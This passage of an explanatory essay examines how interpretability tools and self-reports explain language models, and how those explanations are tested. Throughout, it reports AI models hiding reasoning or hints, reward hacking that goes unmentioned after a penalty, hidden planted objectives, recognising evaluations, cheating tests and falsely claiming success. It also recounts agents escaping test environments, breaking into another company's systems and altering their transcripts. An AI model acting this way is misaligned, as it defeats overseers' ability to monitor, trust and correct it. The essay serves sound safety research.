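Several of the scientific cases had this kind of overlap. Testing on held-out chromosomes could not reveal the effect of Tn5, and the five BPNet models had the same design and used the same experiments. In such cases, researchers could pass another check and learn little more about the error that mattered.

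In real research, nobody knows these percentages, and researchers rarely measure the most important one, the share of false mechanisms that experts find plausible. They could estimate it with a known-answer test by training networks on artificial data with planted mechanisms that do not exist in nature, mixing the resulting maps with maps from real data, and asking experts who don't know which is which to judge them. If the experts found convincing physical reasons for most of the planted mechanisms, their approval of the mechanisms in the real maps would be weak evidence that those mechanisms exist.

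## Explanations of language models: what tests against known facts found

Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue what their developers intend and how to build systems that do, also plant mechanisms in networks and check whether anyone can recover them. Behaviour alone may not show whether a system is pursuing what its developers intend. A language model may give honest answers because training made it honest, or because it has detected a test in which honest answers score well, and its behaviour during the test is the same in both cases. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

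Explanations are one source of that other evidence. Alignment researchers have an advantage over astronomers and biologists because they study the network itself, so they don't have to ask whether it works the way nature does. They can also copy it, change any number inside it and run it again. But they still have to establish that an explanation is faithful. Language models also provide a tempting new kind of explanation, the self-report, which is the model's written account of how it reached an answer.

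### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a self-report that researchers could compare with the model's internal activity. Claude correctly added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. When asked how it did this, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

The researchers had traced the calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its internal activity into features, much as Goodfire did with the Alzheimer's classifier, and worked out which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that computed its last digit exactly. Suppose the first path places the sum between 88 and 97, and the second gives a last digit of 5 because the numbers being added end in 6 and 9. Only 95 fits both, and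 neither path carries a 1.

The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of adding. When it reported using the school method, it made up an account of how it had reached its answer. A mathematician could not have found this error by reading the account, because the school method is valid and gives 95.

The traced procedure is also an explanation, and it could be wrong. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. Changing the model's internal features provides better evidence. When researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and replaced its features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This showed that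 the model was using the intermediate step the researchers had identified.

The researchers also examined the reasoning that models write before answering, known as a chain of thought. For the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal features, which included one for the square root of 64. For the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. The square root example shows that the method can detect a real calculation, but it is an easy case, so the method might still have missed a more diffuse calculation of the cosine. When the researchers suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from it, writing steps that would lead there.

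### Hints that the reasoning did not mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that affected their answer. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option and an answer left in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers allowed for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it switched, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 per cent.

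The researchers had planted the influence themselves, so they did not have to interpret the network's internal activity. In a further experiment, they trained a model in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99 per cent of questions, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

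These rates apply to questions that a model can answer without writing much down. On a harder problem, a model may need to write out intermediate results to reach the answer, and its written reasoning then has to contain more of the real computation. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

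A model that can control how it writes its reasoning might also be able to keep things out of it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Training can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. Reward hacking is when a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task as its developers intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can lower such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training reinforces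 whichever works.

Cheng quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start, and that the 26 per cent rise applies directly to the number of shortcuts:

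| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Unmentioned shortcuts would have quadrupled. Someone monitoring only the wording of the reasoning would have seen a 61 per cent fall and might have concluded that the penalty was working. In the table, most shortcuts still got some mention at the end, so the reasoning had lost much, but not all, of its value as a warning.

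Google also looked at a comparable run after the training process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the idea that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because the penalty rewarded the model for not mentioning hacking. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

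### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

If self-reports and written reasoning are unreliable, researchers can examine the model's internal activity instead, but some tools for doing so give convincing results even on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

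The error came from testing many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of n independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

For 100 tests this is more than 99 per cent, and a brain scan involves thousands.

Méloux and colleagues produced a result like the salmon one using BERT, an early language model. They gave its parameters random values, fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal activity over each sentence. Several of the main patterns in that activity correlated significantly with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, the kind of simple model Goodfire used to look for fragment length, also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it wasn't trained on.

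Correcting for the number of tests would not remove the probe's success, because the probe had found a real relationship between the network's activity and sentiment. Even a random network turns different words into different patterns of activity, so a probe can learn that the pattern for "terrible" tends to go with bad reviews. The information was already in the sentences, and the network preserved it. A probe's success on a trained model therefore does not show that training gave the model a concept of sentiment.

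Some explanation methods give plausible results even on networks with random parameters. A randomisation test showed this for saliency maps of image networks in 2018, and more elaborate tools have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in language models with random parameters. They also cite a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods for matching a network to an algorithm can, in general, succeed on random networks.

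They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against an explicit alternative. The simplest alternative is that training made no difference. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to R copies with random parameters, gives each result a score s, and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies with } s \ge s_{\text{trained}}}{R + 1}$$

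If none of 99 random copies scores as high as the trained network, p is 0.01. The size of the difference matters too. If a probe is right 85 per cent of the time on the trained network and 70 per cent on the random ones, training can account for only 15 percentage points. When Méloux and colleagues tried a test of this kind on probes, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller.

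They call this "a very low bar", and an explanation that passes may still be wrong about what the network learned.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even for a trained network that works perfectly, the usual standards may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps, and the researchers chose two for closer study:

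| Inputs A, B | First method: A or B | First method: not both | Second method: A but not B | Second method: B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first method gives 1 when both of its intermediate steps are 1, and the second gives 1 when either of its steps is 1. Like the two factorial programs, they always give the same answer.

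The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole task on their own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, and found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

Such a large number is possible because a neuron's activity can vary continuously, while a logical step is either true or false. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 for the four pairs of inputs in the table. If everything above 0.2 counts as true, the neuron computes "A or B". With a threshold of 0.5 its output matches A, and with 0.8 it computes "A and B". Each choice limits how later neurons can be interpreted, but many combinations remain.

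They also worked in the other direction, starting from the two methods and searching the network for places that matched the methods' intermediate steps. To test a match, they set an intermediate step in the method to the value it would have for other inputs, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the two gave the same output. A match was perfect if the outputs agreed after every such change. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each method, so a researcher who had tested only one method could have published it with a perfect score.

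As the networks' hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more logical functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

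More than one of these explanations could be true, because a network can contain duplicate routes to the same answer and two explanations may each describe one of them. *The Dead Salmons*, by Méloux and colleagues, describes a 2023 discovery of such duplication in language models, called the "hydra effect". Deleting a component that appeared to cause a behaviour left the behaviour unchanged because other components could produce it too. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in parts that have little effect.

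Language models are far larger than these networks and do far more than compute XOR, so the counts cannot be applied to them. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. For someone who wants only to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets them do so reliably may be good enough. But an alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model is honest or merely recognises when it is being tested needs to choose between two explanations that agree on every test so far.

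### Searching for a planted objective

A planted objective is closer to what alignment researchers need to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They invented the biases and taught the model about them through artificial documents. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate does not belong. The trained model exploited the biases but, according to Anthropic, was reluctant to reveal its goal when asked directly.

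Four teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it. The three with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, using several approaches, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to make the model reveal its goal. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed.

Four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate, and the successful teams combined several techniques, so it is hard to credit any one of them. The training data were especially helpful because they contained documents that described the biases. There might be no such documents for a goal that arose by accident. The teams also knew there was something to find, so the exercise could not show how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

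Later tests replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that a single agent identified the cause of the planted problem in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many independent investigations raised this to 42 per cent.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) re-examined the model that Marks and colleagues had built. They gave auditing agents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Agents with the tool were better at finding the cause than agents without it. Agents with the tool could also find the cause without the training data, which removes one of the main doubts about the earlier result.

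### Translating internal activity into text

The tool, called a natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of numbers h that records the model's internal activity at one point in a text, and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the numbers. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what the activity really encodes, so researchers cannot check the description directly. They train the two copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, and measure their success by the fraction of variance explained:

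$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here ĥ(z) is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activity. A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers first trained the copies on summaries of text, which gave values of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the values to between 0.6 and 0.8.

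A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, because the two copies might be using a private code in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

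False statements are a more serious problem. The researchers checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading, because those claims can be compared with the text itself. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved, so FVE does not measure whether the descriptions are true.

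Another test suggests why. The researchers deleted claims from the descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the topic did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim. The name of the wrong chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, which helps the reconstruction, so training can reward a false detail. The differences were too noisy to use for judging individual claims. Repetition was a better sign, since claims that recurred at several nearby points in the text were more likely to be true.

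All these checks concern the text in front of the model. Alignment researchers care more about claims concerning what the model believes or intends, and they have no text in which to look those up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some of them in other ways:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples.
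- A tool gave the model a wrong result for a sum, 492 instead of 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. Tracing the influence of internal features supported this.
- A user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the change back into internal activity and added it to the model. Odd answers became more common than when they added a random change of activity.

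The first case is the most convincing because the faulty examples existed whether or not the tool was right. The third case is an intervention. It shows that the edited part of the description corresponded to something that affected the answer, but not that the rest of the description was correct. A similar edit, meant to change a poem's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time. Because these are selected cases, we also can't tell from them how often the tool's suggestions were wrong.

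The researchers tested more systematically whether the tool can detect that a model recognises an evaluation when the model doesn't write that it does. They took 50 random points from each transcript, had another model judge the description at each, and flagged the transcript if even one description referred to a test. Checking so many points makes a false alarm more likely, much as in the salmon study. If one description in a thousand wrongly referred to a test, and the errors were independent, the rule would flag about 5 per cent of transcripts by mistake. For comparison, the researchers therefore applied the rule to 50 ordinary transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code. It flagged two, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.

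The tool flagged evaluations more often than real use, including evaluations where the model wrote almost nothing about being tested. Making the scenarios more realistic lowered the rate of flags, as did other changes that should have made the model less suspicious. These results are good evidence that the tool responds to something connected with evaluations. They are weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested, because a contrived scenario might produce a description that mentions tests even if the model had drawn no conclusion about its situation.

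Other tools produce single concepts instead of sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts in a model's middle layers. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, partly because it removes sources of noise and filters out spurious words. They describe the work as preliminary.

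On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was turning from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that could help with safety within 18 months. Full explanations had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving more practical. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on these translation tools, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

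## Relying on AI-generated explanations in alignment research

If a tool's verbal description of a model's internal activity is worrying, someone has to decide whether to retrain the model, delay its release or dismiss the description as wrong. Most of the checks scientists use can be applied to such a description, and several work better on a neural network than on a cell or an ocean. But the decision about release depends on what the model will do later, in situations nobody has tried.

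### What alignment researchers can do that other scientists cannot

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the causal steps inside a network that produce its behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a "strange science". Researchers know every number in a network, but they have to study it by experiment because they can't tell from the numbers how it works. They can measure it exactly, repeat experiments perfectly and change any internal value at any step. A physicist would have to see and move individual atoms at will to be in a similar position.

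The Nanog researchers grew three cell lines for each edit in case an unnoticed change had affected one of them. Researchers who edit a copy of a network know that nothing else differs. Known-answer tests are also more realistic in alignment research. The artificial ocean maps were much simpler than the ocean, whereas Marks and colleagues planted their hidden objective in a real language model.

Alignment research studies the model itself, so a faithful explanation of the model is already a true claim about the thing under study. Doctors learned nothing about the disease from the saliency maps that revealed the X-ray network's reliance on laterality markers, but for anyone studying the network, that reliance was a discovery about their subject.

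However, an explanation is faithful only over some range of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this into their definition. If aᵢ(x) is the network's activity at layer i for input x, and sᵢ(x) is the activity that the explanation predicts, the explanation is faithful over a set of inputs D to the extent that

$$s_i(x) \approx a_i(x) \quad \text{for every layer } i \text{ and every input } x \text{ in } D$$

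This is stricter than asking for the same outputs, but it implies nothing about inputs outside D. Explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge without limit on new data, as Méloux and colleagues warn. So although there is no longer a gap between model and world, there is still one between tested and future behaviour. Further training widens this gap because it produces a different network.

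Researchers also need access to the model, which they don't always have. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They could not run the main model again, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The agents had looked for ways to alter their transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated.

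Some difficulties would have remained even with better access. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, say that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. Repeating an agent's run exactly would also require the same random choices and the same response from every program the agent used.

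### Behaviour that tests may not show

Cosmologists study haloes that have already formed, and climate scientists have at least a few El Niños. The behaviour that most worries alignment researchers may be very rare, or may not exist yet. If a model does something dangerous at a rate r, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 tests will miss it. In a service with a million uses a day, it would occur about ten times daily. When no failure appears in n tests, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so 10,000 clean tests rule out only rates above about one in 3,300. If a good explanation identified what triggers the behaviour, researchers could create that condition on purpose instead of waiting for it.

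This calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. Nanda and colleagues describe a case where it did not. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team used a pair of prompts, designed to differ in whether they suggested a test, to find a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

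That experiment made a test that had stopped working usable again, but the true rate could be higher or lower than 8 per cent. It could be higher because the subtraction only partly removed the model's recognition of tests, or lower because changing a model's activity can itself cause misbehaviour. Nanda and colleagues regard ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work.

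Planted flaws have a similar limitation. Nanda and colleagues note that a lie detector that responds only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now" would get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such statements but would miss strategic deception. Finding planted flaws shows that a method works on flaws of that kind, but nobody knows how closely natural flaws resemble them.

Unlike the galaxies astronomers study, a model changes in response to what researchers reward. Google's accidental penalty changed what a model wrote about its shortcuts but did not make it take fewer of them. Rewarding explanations that reviewers find convincing could have a similar effect, because a false explanation can earn the reward as well as a true one.

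The explainer may also share the faults of the system it explains. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, the component that writes descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the danger from the company's own models, includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. This may catch ordinary mistakes, but it is weak evidence against a flaw that would also affect the reviewer. Using another company's model would help, although models trained on similar text may miss similar problems.

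### How much to ask of an explanation

Some researchers still hope for complete accounts of how networks work. A long-standing obstacle was that many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory was that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have too few neurons to keep them apart, so researchers trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

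In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the image network InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary design improvements that left the network's size and training data unchanged. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open language model have a single main job.

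If this holds up, researchers could study a network's own neurons instead of depending on a second network that may distort them. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that it is unknown whether the same is true of the leading companies' models, because their designs are secret, but expects at least some of the work to carry over. A list of what each neuron does would still fall well short of explaining how millions of them produce a decision.

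Ayonrinde and Jaburi say mechanistic interpretability depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. They also argue that each network has one ideal explanation, given by its actual computations. This is compatible with Méloux and colleagues' finding of many interpretations for one tiny network, because a network can have one true explanation even if the available tests can't distinguish it from the others.

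Nanda and colleagues have given up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal, partly because of their experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activity, but it was never clear what a somewhat smaller error meant for understanding the model. They learned more from testing a concrete prediction, that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data. This prediction turned out to be mostly false.

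The team now judges explanations by objective tasks, such as extracting a planted goal or finding a small change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". In its joint statement, the team more mildly calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several".

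Anthropic's change of priorities in December 2026 went in the same direction. Lindsey cites real incidents as one reason. After a model has attacked someone's computers or tried to cover up a forbidden action, investigators want to know what it was "thinking" and what in its situation led it to act that way. A partial explanation can be enough if they can test the suspected cause.

This approach has critics. In the discussion beneath the DeepMind post, one researcher objected that demanding results within ten years steers people away from deep discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that performance measures crowd out understanding, and that a tool that puts a model's activity into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results support this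 criticism, because false claims remained common as reconstruction improved. The objection about deep discoveries is harder to assess, but a company about to release a model can't wait for them.

Other researchers doubt that any current evidence can rule out misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that unknown, severe misalignment that broadly affects its models' behaviour is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, a review of how the company trained these models, and its alignment tests. It lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks and that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

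In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review but did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was checking it.

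Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field as a whole has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it.

As with the scientists' checks, more evidence may not help much if all of it can fail for the same reason. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, AISI, 2026) identifies this problem as one of the hardest parts of judging whether a system is safe. For example, a misaligned model that recognises every test could pass all of them, however many researchers add.

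METR's doubts are compatible with the DeepMind and Anthropic programmes. A tool that leads researchers to faulty training examples is useful even if it misses most problems. But researchers need a tool that rarely misses a serious hidden problem before they can claim that a model has none, and nobody can measure how often a tool misses naturally occurring flaws without a list of the flaws that exist.

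### AI systems that do alignment research

AI agents have begun to do some of this research. They generate test scenarios and monitor other models. In a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues, which Bowkis and colleagues cite, agents tried to improve scores on alignment measures. In the auditing experiments, agents looked for planted problems, and researchers compared the agents' answers with the known cause. Goodfire has used automated methods to write explanations of when individual neurons become active. Researchers can check each explanation by using it to predict the neuron's activity on new text.

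None of these checks depends on how convincing an explanation sounds, so each is much better than asking a reader to approve the explanation. But a score can improve for the wrong reason, for example if a model gets better at recognising honesty tests without becoming more honest.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, such as raising an auditing agent's success rate, they check whether a clear measurement improved. In "normal science", such as finding out why a model answers in Russian, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data and predicts something new, or whether the mathematics is correct. Conceptual research has no such tests, so people mostly have to think about whether the argument is right. Deciding whether today's experiments are evidence about a far more capable system is largely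 conceptual.

Carlsmith thinks conceptual work can be evaluated, but notes that people have often failed to agree in fields such as philosophy and futurism. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using large amounts of it to test ways of evaluating conceptual work. A commenter on the essay's forum version replied that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. That is true, but while later experiments can expose a bad concept in biology, they may come too late to correct a bad argument about whether to release a dangerous system.

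Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, even about AI agents that are not deliberately sabotaging the work. Physicists believed for decades in an aether that carried light until experiments corrected them, but in alignment, an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. Tasks that look easy to check also contain many small judgments, such as which behaviours to test for and how to interpret a transcript. For example, an agent might name a file *scheming_test.py*, revealing to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

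They also argue that training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to find them. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 90 per cent of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 8 noticeable errors and 20 unnoticed ones remain. The total falls from 100 to 28, but the share that reviewers miss rises from 20 per cent to 71 per cent. Someone who counted only the errors reviewers found would think the reports had improved tenfold.

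Researchers already have reason to be cautious about AI-generated explanations. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. Researchers can catch such errors fairly easily when a program can check the result, but a misjudgment about what an experiment implies is harder to catch.

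Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about whether success on checkable work will carry over to work that is harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues accept that it might, but point out that nobody can measure this directly, because there is no reliable way to score the harder-to-check work.

### Checking one explanation before acting on it

Suppose a coding model falsely claims to have run tests in 200 of 1,000 trial runs. An AI auditing agent uses a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text, and proposes that the model has learned graders read only its final summary. The example is invented, but a careful team could run all of the following checks.

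The team begins with a rival explanation that makes different predictions. For example, the model may lose track of what it has done when its work log gets long. The team also tests both explanations on new tasks, because the agent may have considered dozens of ideas and kept the one that happened to fit the first runs best.

Next the team tests the agent by giving it transcripts from an earlier version of the model that never misreports and asking why that version misreports. If the agent blames graders again, its explanation probably reflects its own expectations. The team also compares the tool's descriptions of honest and dishonest runs. If the descriptions mention graders equally often in both, they cannot explain the difference.

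Suppose the explanation survives. The team then changes the instructions and the length of the log, with 1,000 runs for each combination:

| False reports per 1,000 runs | Ordinary instructions | Told that a reviewer will rerun every test |
|---|---|---|
| Long log | 200 | 110 |
| Short log | 190 | 100 |

Shortening the log makes little difference, which is evidence against the rival explanation. When the log is long, mentioning a reviewer prevents 90 false reports, a difference of more than five standard errors. But the extra sentence might just make the model more careful, so the team also tests a sentence that asks for careful work without mentioning a reviewer. If the model produces 185 false reports with that sentence, general carefulness explains little of the effect.

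The team then looks for the cause inside the model. It identifies a pattern of activity associated with a grader who sees only the summary, subtracts it, and compares the effect with that of subtracting random patterns of the same size. Suppose false reports fall to 120, random patterns have no effect, and the model still completes as many tasks as before. This supports the explanation and makes it unlikely that the drop came from general damage to the model. If subtracting the pattern had changed nothing, the explanation could still have been right, because networks can often produce the same behaviour in several ways.

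The explanation also implies that something in training rewarded false summaries. The team searches the training data, finds examples that did, and repeats the last stage of training without them. It also repeats the stage with them, since any new training run might change the rate of false reports. If the model makes 115 false reports without the examples and about 200 with them, the team has good evidence that the examples caused some of the problem. But more than half of the false reports remain, so they must have at least one other cause.

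How much evidence the team needs depends on what it wants to do. A program that compares each summary with the log is worth adding even if the explanation is wrong. The team now has roughly enough evidence to remove the faulty examples from future training. It would be a mistake to tell users that the problem is fixed. It would also be a mistake to penalise the model whenever the tool's descriptions mention graders, because training might change the descriptions without changing the behaviour, as happened with the written reasoning at Google.

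The team should also test the retrained model on a task other than coding, such as summarising documents. If the original model often claimed to have read files it never opened, and the retrained one does so less often, the explanation has correctly predicted behaviour it wasn't based on. If the rate stays the same, the team has reduced a problem with test reports but still doesn't know how the model will behave on other tasks when its claims seem unlikely to be checked.
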